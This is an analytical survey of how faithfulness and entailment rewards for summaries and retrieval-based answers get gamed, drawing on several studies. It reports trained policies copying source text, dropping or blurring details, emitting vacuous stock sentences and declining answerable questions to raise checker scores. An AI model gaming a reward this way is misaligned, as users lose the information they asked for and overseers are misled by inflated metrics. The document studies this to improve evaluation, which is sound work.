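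Early work on summaries measured entailment against a human-written reference. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the reference summary as the premise and each sentence of the generated summary as a hypothesis. The same researchers had earlier used entailment to correct a phrase-matching reward for video captions, in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017). For summaries, the reward was

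average entailment probability × (tokens in the generated summary / tokens in the reference)

Researchers knew from the start that very short sentences earned misleadingly high entailment scores, and they added the length ratio to correct for this. A summary a fifth as long as the reference keeps only a fifth of its score. But the ratio has no upper limit, so the formula also rewards summaries for being longer than the reference.

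On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the reward raised the average entailment score only from 27.2% to 29.0%. It did not increase copying, as the share of four-word sequences that do not occur in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. Using the reference as the premise offers some protection against copying, because a sentence copied from the article earns little unless the reference contains the same information. Pasunuru and Bansal also tried the full article as the premise, which worked less well, probably because their entailment model had never trained on such long texts.

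Pang, Lelkes and colleagues (2021), in *AgreeSum*, trained a model to summarize what up to four articles about the same event have in common. For each article, an entailment model returned 1 if the article entailed the summary and −1 if it didn't, and the reward was the sum of these scores. Human raters found the summary supported in 66.0% of article-summary pairs, compared with 50.7% for a model with similar supervised training but no entailment reward. The rewarded model also copied more, taking 36.4% of its four-word sequences from the articles, compared with 12.8% for the unrewarded model. Some of this copying may come from the supervised training, because a model that had only the first stage of that training copied even more than the rewarded one.

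Pang and colleagues needed a second training signal to keep the summaries readable. It came from a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's summaries from human ones. When they removed this signal and kept the entailment reward, the output degenerated so badly that they omitted it from their results.

### Rewarding support from the article itself

Roit and colleagues studied a reward of this kind in much more detail. They worked mainly with XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary. They started from T5 models that had already learned to summarize in the ordinary way, by imitating references. For each article, the policy wrote a summary, and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored it. The reward was

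(1 − α) × log P(entailment) + α × log(π_SL(summary) / π_RL(summary))

The first term is the entailment reward, which the policy receives only at the last token. The second is the KL penalty, where π_SL is the supervised starting model and π_RL is the policy.

The formula for the best possible policy shows what α does. With this reward, it becomes

π*(summary) ∝ π_SL(summary) × P(entailment)^((1 − α) / α)

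The exponent is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. If the starting model was equally likely to write two summaries, one with an entailment probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.5, the best policy would write the first about 320 times as often as the second for α = 0.1, and 13 times as often for α = 0.2. The checker accepts both the empty bridge summary (0.98) and the good one (0.86), and the frequency of the empty one relative to the good one would rise only by a factor of 3.2 or 1.7. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but the logarithm puts most of the pressure on avoiding rejection and relatively little on raising the entailment probability of summaries that the checker already accepts.

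Roit and colleagues trained one model with a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and another with a strong one (α = 0.2). They also sampled more randomly from the weak-penalty model during training, so the penalty alone may not account for the differences between the two. They compared both with the supervised model, a model trained only on examples that passed the checker, and one trained with control tokens. The table shows the results for the 11-billion-parameter summarizers. Q² is a separate faithfulness metric based on questions and answers. Raters judged summaries of 100 test articles.

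| Training | Checker accepts | Q² | ROUGE-2 | Length in tokens | Raters: supported | Raters: has main idea | Raters: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 41.1 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 21.4 | 20.7 | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% |
| Control tokens | 71.6% | 43.3 | 22.7 | 20.9 | not rated | not rated | not rated |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 48.4 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% |
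| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 54.8 | 20.0 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that raters found supported more than doubled. Filtering with the same checker raised that share by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. One likely reason is that a filter only removes bad examples written by other people, whereas the reward responds to the policy's own mistakes. Q², which was not used in training, also rose far more with the reward than with filtering.

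Three people rated each summary, and all three agreed on whether the summary was supported in 60% of cases. The paper's margin of error, about 5.6 points, is somewhat too narrow because it treats the 300 ratings per system as independent, but a gain of 29 points is still far too large to be noise.

The benefit depended on how many of the supervised model's summaries the checker rejected. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries, the checker already accepted 94.1% of them. The reward raised this to 99.4%, while ROUGE hardly changed and length fell only from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens.

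### What the policy changed to earn the reward

With the weak penalty, coverage on XSum (the share of a summary's words that occur in the article) rose from 69% to 75%, and density rose from 0.79 to 0.98. Density this low means the matches were mostly single words, so the policy did not raise its score mainly by copying whole phrases. Roit and colleagues took the higher coverage as a sign that the policy was using fewer invented terms.

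Saying less was a more important way to pass the checker. The researchers saved the model with the stronger penalty every 4,000 steps and had each version summarize the same 200 articles. They examined 60 summaries where the checker's verdict changed from one version to the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. The policy had dropped a detail in 27 of them and replaced a specific statement with a more general one in 13. Some summaries changed in several ways, so the two counts may overlap.

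One summary first said that two astronauts had landed in Florida, and later said that they had returned to Earth. Another first said that Afghan forces had "repelled an advance" by the Taliban, and later that they had been battling them. Both changes make the sentence safer and less informative. A third summary first reported two arrests on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy's death at a water park. The later version left out the suspected crime and gave the boy's age as four. The checker rejected the first version and accepted the later one, although at least one of the ages must be wrong.

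In 16 of the 60 summaries, the policy changed the central claim, which could correct a real mistake. Dropping a detail can also help the reader, for example when a summary mentions Florida but the article never does.

The model with the weak penalty wrote summaries 18% shorter than the supervised model's, which by itself should make errors rarer. If each token carried the same independent risk of an unsupported detail, shortening the supervised model's summaries by 18% would raise the share of supported summaries from 27% to about 35%. Raters judged 57% to be supported, so length alone can't explain the gain. This estimate assumes that the policy cuts words at random, and a policy that cuts the riskiest details first would gain more from the same reduction.

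The human raters judged whether a summary was comprehensible, supported by the article, faithful to its main idea and concise, but not whether it left out anything useful. The instructions told them to mark a summary as not concise if it contained any detail that wasn't central, so dropping details could improve its ratings on two of the four questions. The rise in salience, the share of summaries that captured the main idea, is better evidence that readers benefited, because a summary that had become too vague would have failed the main-idea question.

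### The gap between the checker and the raters

The checker accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the model with the weak penalty, but raters found only 56.6% supported, a gap of 38 points. The gap was already 37 points before reinforcement learning, when the checker accepted 63.9% of the supervised model's summaries and raters found 27.3% supported. Training raised the checker's figure by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so the final gap alone does not show that the policy learned to exploit the checker.

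Much of the gap reflects a difference in standards. Raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation, so one unsupported job title was enough to fail a summary. The checker, by contrast, passed a summary if it rated entailment as more likely than not. By the raters' standard, only 23.6% of the BBC's own opening sentences were supported by the rest of the article.

Most of the remaining unsupported summaries were of this minor kind. By majority vote, raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the model with the weak penalty. Of these, 28 made a small addition, such as a name, number, place or role, five contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his job. The reward model had accepted most of the 39. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on facts learned in training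 instead of on the article.

Training also changed which errors were left, so strictness doesn't account for everything. Raters rejected 72.7% of the supervised model's summaries. The checker accepted 36.6 percentage points more summaries than the raters did, so at least half of the rejected summaries must have passed the checker. The same calculation gives at least 88% for the model with the weak penalty. These figures are rough because the checker scored the whole test set, while the raters scored only 100 articles. They suggest that training removed many of the errors the checker could detect and left the ones it couldn't.

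A checker in this position doesn't reliably measure the remaining errors, even if the policy never learned to exploit it. The nearly constant gap is no evidence that undetected errors became more common overall. New undetected errors could still have replaced old ones, and only human ratings from several points in training would show whether this happened.

### Small models and unstable training

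Roit and colleagues also applied the reward to T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters, using the same settings as the large model's run with the stronger penalty. The checker's acceptance rate rose for all three models. Summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. This is the clearest case of gaming in the study, because the run would have looked successful from the acceptance rate alone.

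The researchers suggest two explanations. A larger policy may be better able to earn a high reward while keeping the KL penalty low. A larger starting model may also be better at assigning low probability to uninformative or copied summaries, which would make the penalty more effective. The settings may have mattered too, since they were tuned mainly on the largest model. With adjusted settings, a model of the smallest size did better. The checker's acceptance rate rose from 52.4% to 79.9%, and the model's summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, compared with 20.5 for its supervised counterpart.

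*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports similar instability. In early trials with metric scores as the reward, training often caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. Avoiding this required a large summarizer and a large metric model, which took a great deal of computation.

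Ye and colleagues used DPO instead. For each article, they had a summarizer generate two similar summaries, then scored both with a version of SummaC and with a metric of similarity in meaning between the summary and the article. They kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. Requiring agreement can filter out errors peculiar to one metric, but it doesn't protect against a shortcut that raises both scores.

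The method never caused catastrophic forgetting in the experiments. On XSum, it raised the score of BART, a 406-million-parameter summarizer, from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore, a checker not used to label the pairs. Three larger models gained between 0.7 and 16.1 points.

Overall quality did not improve. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of 500 XSum articles for informativeness, readability and accuracy, it chose the new BART summaries over the old ones 51.4% of the time, which is close to a tie. For the three larger models, it chose the new summaries only 39% to 44% of the time. Its stated reason was that the summaries it preferred had more detail. Ye and colleagues regard some of that detail as unnecessary, and a language model's preference for detail doesn't prove that readers need it. Even so, the stable method had trained the models to leave information out.

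## Copying the source to raise the score

A sentence copied word for word from a source is almost always supported by it. The few exceptions come from lost context, as when the source reported a claim only to reject it. Rewording is harder because the model has to understand the passage and express its meaning in other words, and any mistake in meaning makes the sentence unsupported. A model can therefore raise its entailment score by copying more, without getting better at rewording.

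Copying also makes methods for reducing errors hard to judge, since a new summarizer may score higher simply because it copies more.

### Comparing summarizers at equal levels of copying

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much copying alone can raise faithfulness. They used Gigaword, in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and a collection of how-to instructions from WikiHow. They sorted the training examples by coverage, the share of the reference summary's words that occur in the source, then split them into quarters and trained a separate BART summarizer on each. The four models had no special mechanism for avoiding errors, so a line through their results gives the faithfulness to expect at each level of copying. A system improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if its faithfulness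 is above this control line.

Three annotators judged each system's summaries of 200 articles. The table gives the Gigaword results. "Faithful" is the average share of annotators who accepted a summary. The last column gives the control line's value at the system's coverage, interpolated linearly between neighbouring quarters.

| System | Coverage | Faithful | Control line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
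| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Ordinary model, all data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE training are earlier methods for reducing unsupported content. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. DAE training uses a checker to judge individual grammatical links between words, and trains the summarizer only on the words that pass. Both methods beat the ordinary model by 3 to 4 points and copied more than it did. Neither beat the control line on Gigaword, although DAE training did on WikiHow.

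Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the gains of such methods come mainly from copying, but their figures support a weaker claim. The ordinary model lies almost 4 points below the line. Loss Truncation added 3.4 points of coverage and 3.8 points of faithfulness. Along the line, that much extra coverage brings only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, so extra copying doesn't explain most of the gain. The comparison does show that a model trained on a suitably extractive part of the data, with no other help, would have done about as well. With 200 articles per system, gaps of a point or two could be due to chance.

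Their selector starts with four candidate summaries, one from each quarter's model. A checker fine-tuned on the human judgments scores them, and the selector picks the one with the lowest coverage among those that pass a threshold. Above the threshold, a copied summary gains nothing from scoring 0.99 instead of 0.90, whereas an ordinary reranker would prefer the higher score. The selector's summaries were slightly more faithful than the ordinary model's, with much lower coverage, and were 2.5 points above the control line. Versions with other thresholds also lay above the line, though all chose from the same candidates. The method needs human labels for each kind of text because the checker did not transfer well without fine-tuning.

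Better selection could achieve much more. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to select summaries, the selected summaries were 98.0% faithful with a coverage of only 63.6%. The faithfulness figure is somewhat inflated because they used the same judgments to pick and grade the summaries. Even so, for most articles at least one model had written a faithful summary without relying heavily on the source's wording.

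Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied the amount of copying within a single trained model. While the model writes, the search multiplies a candidate's probability by a discount for each fragment it has copied:

discount = 2^(−L² / h²)

L is the fragment's length and h is an adjustable parameter. With h = 4, a four-word fragment halves the probability and an eight-word fragment cuts it to a sixteenth. Inverting the discount rewards copying. Dreyer and colleagues applied this to BART models trained on different news datasets. For each of 17 settings, annotators judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries.

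In every model, faithfulness fell as copying fell. For the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of supported sentences dropped from 94.8% with the copying reward to 76.7% with the strongest discount. One example concerns a panda cub that made its public debut in a five-minute video. Two summaries that stay fairly close to the article get this right. The most reworded one incorrectly says that the cub was born that day and that the birth lasted five minutes.

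However, the models also differed at equal levels of copying. At 50% on Dreyer and colleagues' abstractiveness scale, which measures rewording from 0 to 100%, the CNN and Daily Mail model had 84.4% of its sentences supported and the XSum model only 56.7%. Copying is one of several influences on faithfulness, and training data is another. Human judges preferred the CNN and Daily Mail summaries produced with a moderate discount for their informativeness and coherence, even though the share of supported sentences had fallen from 91.2% to 87.0%.

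Dreyer and colleagues compare faithfulness without rewording to precision without recall, because both are trivial to achieve. They propose a combined score, (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness) / 3. The analogy is useful but imperfect, because a reader always loses something when recall is low but may lose nothing when wording is copied. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the combined score is highest for the strongest discount, even though nearly a quarter of the sentences were unsupported at that setting. Reporting faithfulness and abstractiveness separately avoids this problem.

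### Copied and authored sentences in longer answers

Pham and colleagues looked for the same effect in answers written from retrieved passages. They sampled eight answers per question from each of four language models, on four collections of questions. According to the checker they later used as the reward, authored sentences (those with a copy share below one half) were unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the collection. For Qwen3.5-9B, 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones were unsupported on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, the rates were 23.9% for authored sentences and 3.0% for copied ones.

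Checkers score copied sentences higher than authored ones, and human labels suggest that this is largely correct rather than just a bias toward familiar wording. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with about 131,000 sentences, people marked unsupported content in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. That gap is wider than most of the checkers estimate, so a more accurate checker would also score copied sentences higher.

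Copied sentences can still contain errors because up to half their words may be new. In the invented bridge example, "Engineers had found cracks in two of its five supports in March" has a copy share of 0.92, but the source gives the month as February.

The effect also doesn't depend on how one separates copied from authored sentences. Pham and colleagues took authored sentences with some real content and sorted them into thirds by how closely they resembled a sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A model can raise its score by staying close to the source's wording, even if it never copies five words in a row.

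The score favours copying even when no model is trained on it. When Pham and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of the eight answers to each question, those answers copied more than average for every model and every collection. A best-of-n reranker using this reward would therefore select answers that copy more.

### How much the reward pays for copying

The faithfulness reward R, the share of an answer's sentences that the checker accepts, splits neatly into a copied part and an authored part. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts. Then

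R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

Write ρ for the copied share of the answer, n_c / n. The authored share is 1 − ρ, so

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

When the support rates are fixed, R is linear in ρ, and it increases with ρ whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones.

Suppose authored sentences score s_a = 0.85 and copied sentences score s_c = 0.96. An answer that is 30% copied scores 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.11 = 0.883, and one that is 70% copied scores 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.11 = 0.927, even though the authored sentences are no more reliable. To reach 0.927 while still copying 30%, the model would have to raise s_a to 0.913, which means cutting the error rate in its authored sentences from 15% to just under 9%. The 0.11 gap is invented but realistic, since the gaps measured on the training questions ranged from 0.071 to 0.123 across the four models.

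The formula understates the incentive if a policy copies selectively. An answer with three copied sentences, all supported, and seven authored ones, six of them supported, has an R of 0.9. If the model replaces the unsupported sentence with a copied one, R rises to 1.0, a much larger gain than the formula predicts for one more copied sentence. The support rate of the authored sentences also rises, from six in seven to six in six, although those six sentences are unchanged. A lower error rate among authored sentences therefore shows better grounding only if the model still writes as many of them.

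### What models learn from this reward

Pham and colleagues trained models on R with plain GRPO (no KL penalty), and also with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by R. The table shows the results on ASQA. Exact match is the share of the dataset's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer, so it reflects how much of the requested information a reader gets. The last column is the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, meaning the checker would accept them from the question alone.

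| Model and training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Answers with no authored sentence | Exact match | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained on R | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 15.4% | 45.5 | 21.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 81.0% | 27.6 | 18.1% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 37.2% | 41.8 | 16.9% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 24.7% | 43.8 | 21.5% |
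| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained on R | 87.3 | 45.5% | 24 | 47.9% | 35.2 | 25.8% |
| Plain GRPO | 99.8 | 4.6% | 8 | 5.2% | 0.5 | 58.9% |

GRPO raised Qwen's reward close to its maximum, but the answers lost over a third of the reference facts they had contained. Most of the trained model's answers had no authored sentences, even though the prompt had told it to answer "in your own words", an instruction the reward did not enforce. A different checker accepted 96.1% of the few authored sentences that remained, up from 82.5%, which on its own would look like a large improvement in grounding.

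Answer length fell within the first quarter of training, and the copy share passed 70% by the midpoint. Short copied answers do well under this reward because one copied sentence scores about as high as ten.

DPO produced a milder version of the same change. To remove the incentive to copy, Pham and colleagues also trained on pairs whose answers had nearly equal copy shares and about the same number of sentences. The copy share still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%. One likely reason is that the better-supported answer in such a pair tends to stay closer to the passages in ways the copy measure misses, and the model generalizes from that to outright copying.

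Llama-3.1-8B's copy share instead collapsed under plain GRPO, and the model settled on stock sentences such as "A song was released." Copying is thus one easy way to raise the score, and which one a policy finds can depend on the model. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so they don't show how reliably either model would repeat its behavior. Adding a KL penalty or a copying penalty moved Qwen towards other shortcuts. Long copied phrases remained rare in the summarization experiments of Roit and colleagues, which used a KL penalty from the start.

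### Why the advantage doesn't discourage copying

GRPO assigns a single advantage to each answer, so a copied sentence can be reinforced because of the sentences around it. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences and one unsupported. If the reward is the fraction of sentences that are supported, the answers score 1 and 2/3. With only these two answers in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the copied sentence more likely and the second answer's two supported sentences less likely.

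Pham and colleagues counted how often this happens in about 150,000 sentences from the untrained models' answers. GRPO has no effect on a sentence if its answer's reward equals the group average, which was true of half the copied sentences. Among the sentences it did affect, it pushed up 72.0% of the copied ones, 75.5% of the grounded ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 20.7% of the unsupported authored ones. The advantage therefore discourages most unsupported sentences but barely separates copied sentences from grounded ones.

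A model that tries to write a grounded sentence sometimes produces an unsupported or vacuous one instead, so the slight edge for grounded sentences in these percentages doesn't make writing safer than copying. When the three kinds of authored sentence are combined, GRPO pushed up about 61% of those it moved, compared with 72% for copied sentences. Copying is therefore safer, and an answer-level advantage does nothing to offset this because its calculation doesn't take into account where a sentence came from.

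### The argument for training models to copy

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) make much the same observation but propose training models to copy. In the RAGTruth answers, models that copied more also had fewer unsupported passages. Language models sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the text they are given, which is dangerous in fields like medicine. Quoting avoids paraphrasing errors, and readers can check quoted text by finding the same words in the source.

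The method first prompts a model to build answers from the source's own sentences. One prompt only reorders the sentences, another adds short transitions, and a third has a reviewer model request revisions until the answer copies enough of the source. Filters then remove answers that are unsupported, irrelevant or hard to read. DPO on only 365 questions with their source texts trains the final model to prefer the best copied answer over the alternatives.

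FaithEval is a multiple-choice test in which the source texts contradict common knowledge and the correct option is whatever the text states. The trained models scored 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points above the best competing method. Llama-3-8B, for instance, reached 92.8% against 80.2%. This is good evidence that training made the models defer to the source, but it can't show that copied answers serve readers better, because the models output only a single letter in this part of the evaluation.

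The training set also gave the method some help. Long and colleagues took 241 of the 365 training questions from FaithEval, although they removed them from the test. The preferred training answers for these questions also ended with the correct option. In an ablation with Llama-3.1-8B on a different dataset, ConFiQA, accuracy often fell close to the untrained model's when the researchers left out these final answers. It also fell when they replaced the copied answers with ordinary ones, so copying does seem to help. On the three parts of ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B trained with the method scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best competitor that, like it, had not trained on that dataset.

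In their comparison with CoCoLex, a method that encourages copying during generation, choosing the right passage evidently mattered more than the amount copied. On Llama-3-8B, nearly all of CoCoLex's words came from the source (a coverage of 0.99), often in very long runs, but its responses contained the correct FaithEval answer only 17.9% of the time. The Copy-Paste model had a coverage of 0.84, and its responses contained the correct answer 37.2% of the time. A simple instruction to rely on the source gave a coverage of 0.55 and the correct answer 34.2% of the time.

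### Copying and perceived usefulness in search

Users' reactions to copied answers are harder to measure. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested four search engines that wrote answers with citations, using 1,450 queries in early 2023. Annotators rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5 before checking its sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. BLEU measures how much each sentence's word sequences overlap with the evidence on the cited page.

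| Search engine | Citation precision | Similarity to source (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived usefulness and 0.80 with similarity to the source. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both, since copied text is nearly always supported but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but irrelevant.

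The example is convincing, but the correlations come from four engines that differed in many other ways. If two normally distributed measures were unrelated, four data points would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.80 one time in five. The usefulness ratings span less than 0.3 points, and Bing Chat accounts for much of the pattern. Perceived usefulness is also a flawed measure, because a fluent answer can seem helpful even when it is unsupported. YouChat received the highest rating, yet its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its statements. The study supports the idea that copying can make answers less useful, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

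### When copying serves the reader

Whether copying counts as gaming depends on the task. Someone who asks what a contract says about termination, or what dose a drug label recommends, usually wants the exact words. Pham and colleagues accept this and note that plain faithfulness rewards already produce verbatim quotation for applications that need it.

Copying also works well when one passage answers the question directly. Long and colleagues divided a set of biomedical questions by whether experts had agreed on the answer immediately or had to negotiate it. For Llama-3-8B, their training raised accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on the questions with immediate agreement, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on the negotiated ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the negotiated questions fell slightly. They suggest that the texts for negotiated questions may contain no single fragment that answers the question.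 Similarly, Liu observed in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that the search engines did fairly well when they could copy from a web page but struggled to combine information from several.

Copying becomes gaming when it replaces the work the user asked for and the score rises anyway. Qwen trained with plain GRPO is a clear case, because the prompt asked for original wording and the answers lost much of the requested information. The DPO models are a less clear case. They copied more and lost a few points of exact match, but the model trained on unmatched pairs also declined fewer questions, and a user who doesn't mind quotation might see little harm.

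Quoted text can serve as its own evidence if readers can see which words are quoted and can get to the passage they came from. An answer that combines copied fragments without marking them looks like the model's own synthesis, and readers have to search the source to discover that it isn't.

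## Shorter, vaguer, hedged and off-topic answers

A model writing in its own words can also raise its score by claiming less. It can leave details out, replace them with general statements, hedge them or decline to answer. It can also fill an answer with true statements that don't address the question.

### Why weakening a sentence is always safe

Suppose a document D entails a statement H, and H entails a weaker statement H′. Then D also entails H′. With ⊨ standing for "entails":

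if D ⊨ H and H ⊨ H′, then D ⊨ H′

The same holds for probabilities, since H′ is true whenever H is true and P(H′ | D) is therefore at least as high as P(H | D). A perfect checker would therefore never score a sentence lower for being weaker. The weakest statement is a tautology, which is true whatever the document contains.

The table weakens one sentence from the invented bridge article step by step.

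| Sentence | What it no longer tells the reader |
|---|---|
| The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars from 1 May. | |
| The town council voted to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars from 1 May. | When the vote took place |
| The town council voted to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars. | When the closure starts |
| The town council voted to close a bridge to cars. | Which bridge |
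| The town council made a decision about a bridge. | What it decided |
| The town council made a decision. | What the decision concerned |
| Someone made a decision. | Who made it |
| Either someone made a decision or nobody did. | Anything at all |

By strict logic, the article entails all eight sentences, and each step removes something the writer could have got wrong. Korman and colleagues' proposed definition would exclude the eighth sentence as an irrelevant tautology, but not the seventh.

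The number of words or details in a sentence is only a rough guide to how much it claims, because deleting words doesn't always weaken it. "The council voted to close the bridge" leaves out "to cars" and so implies that pedestrians can't cross either, which the article contradicts. Removing details from a negated sentence can also make it stronger. "The council did not vote to close any bridge" entails "The council did not vote to close the Harbour Street bridge to cars from 1 May", so the longer sentence is weaker. "Every" has a similar effect, since "every bridge passed inspection" entails "every bridge in the north passed inspection".

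### Why leaving details out pays

Weakening a claim doesn't lower the score of a model that never makes mistakes, and it raises the expected score of one that does. The arithmetic is the same as for the filter that favoured short summaries. If each detail is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a sentence with one detail passes a perfect checker 90% of the time and a sentence with five passes only 59% of the time. A reinforcement learning policy can go further than a filter by learning to write sentences with fewer details.

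Some of these omissions help the reader. Suppose a sentence has four details that are each 98% likely to be right and one that is 60% likely. It passes 55% of the time, and without the doubtful detail it would pass 92% of the time. Dropping one of the reliable details as well raises this only to 94%, but that still increases the expected reward.

A simple model of the reader's interest shows what the reward leaves out. If a correct detail is worth 1 to the reader and a wrong one costs c, then a detail with probability p of being right is worth including when

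p − (1 − p) × c > 0, or equivalently p > c / (1 + c)

A detail that is 90% likely to be right is worth including unless a mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a correct detail does good. The faithfulness reward R gives no credit for adding a correct detail, so any detail with some chance of being wrong can only lower the expected score of its sentence.

Omitting or softening claims can raise a score substantially without any new knowledge. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used web searches to estimate how reliable each step of a model's reasoning was. GPT-5 then revised the model's answers, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the share of claims with support on the web rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. The revision targeted the claims most likely to be wrong, so it wasn't gaming. But a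 reward based on that share alone would be just as high for a model that simply dropped whatever was hard to verify.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the base Qwen2.5-14B model to answer long questions from memory. The main part of the reward was a small model's average estimate of how likely each claim was to be true. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall, measured as the number of supported claims relative to a fixed target, fell from 0.661 to 0.369.

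An automatic judge also preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in only 36.8% of comparisons on a second benchmark and 15.3% on a third. Recall didn't fall on those two, so a lack of facts can't fully explain why the answers lost. When Li and colleagues gave half the weight to agreement with a checklist of verified facts, including how many the answer covered, LongWiki recall was 0.681 and precision was 0.552. The win rates on the other two benchmarks were then 94.6% and 65.5%.

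### Vague and vacuous sentences

A model can replace a detail with something more general instead of dropping it. Some of the policies that Roit and colleagues trained did both. A perfect checker accepts the general version whenever it accepts the specific one, and often even when it rejects the specific one.

Some prompts for automatic judges explicitly exempt vague answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a prompt for finding hallucinations by comparing an answer with a reference answer. It counts contradictions and false specific details, but includes the rule "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination". Under a prompt for detecting factual contradictions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a claim that is merely unsupported or uncertain doesn't count, although a separate prompt covers claims that nobody can substantiate.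 These are reasonable ways to define particular errors, and neither judge measures entailment by a supplied source. But using such a verdict as a reward would encourage a model to replace a date that might be wrong with "some time ago".

The extreme case is the vacuous sentence, which needs no evidence at all. Pham and colleagues detect it by running the checker a second time with the question q in place of the retrieved passages:

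a sentence s is vacuous if g(s, q) ≥ κ

As before, g is the checker's probability of support and κ is one half. If the question is about a song, "The song was released" passes this test.

Vacuous sentences are common even in ordinary answers. Before any training on the faithfulness reward, they made up 17% of the supported sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words on RAGTruth's questions, and 39% on ELI5's. Many answers open by restating the question, which does the reader little harm. An increase in vacuous sentences during training is therefore stronger evidence of gaming than their presence alone.

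The test also misses some empty text. If the question is why the council closed the bridge, the answer "Several factors contributed to the decision" tells the reader almost nothing. But it doesn't follow from the question, because there might have been only one factor, so it passes as non-vacuous.

### Refusals

A refusal makes no claims about the subject that could be wrong. Its score depends on the metric. Li and colleagues assign a truthfulness reward of 0 to an answer that makes no claims. The reward used by Pham and colleagues, however, treats "The passages do not contain the answer" like any other sentence, and the checker may accept it.

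The checker could reasonably accept or reject a refusal that says the passages don't contain the answer. Passages rarely state what they leave out, but a reader could infer it by looking through them. In practice the checker seems to accept most refusals, since one model that Pham and colleagues trained declined 64.5% of ASQA questions with an average reward of 92%. When asked what Linux is, what it does and why it is popular, that model replied that the passages did not contain the answer, although they described Linux as an operating system much like UNIX and as a secure, fast and reliable option for web hosting.

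Refusing is the right response when the passages don't help. An automatic judge found that the models were right to refuse 85.4% of the questions they declined before training. In 181 cases, a model trained with a different reward answered a question that the untrained model had rightly declined. The judge mostly preferred the refusals, giving the new answers a win rate of 32.3%. A rise in refusals is therefore a sign of gaming only if the model declines questions that its sources answer.

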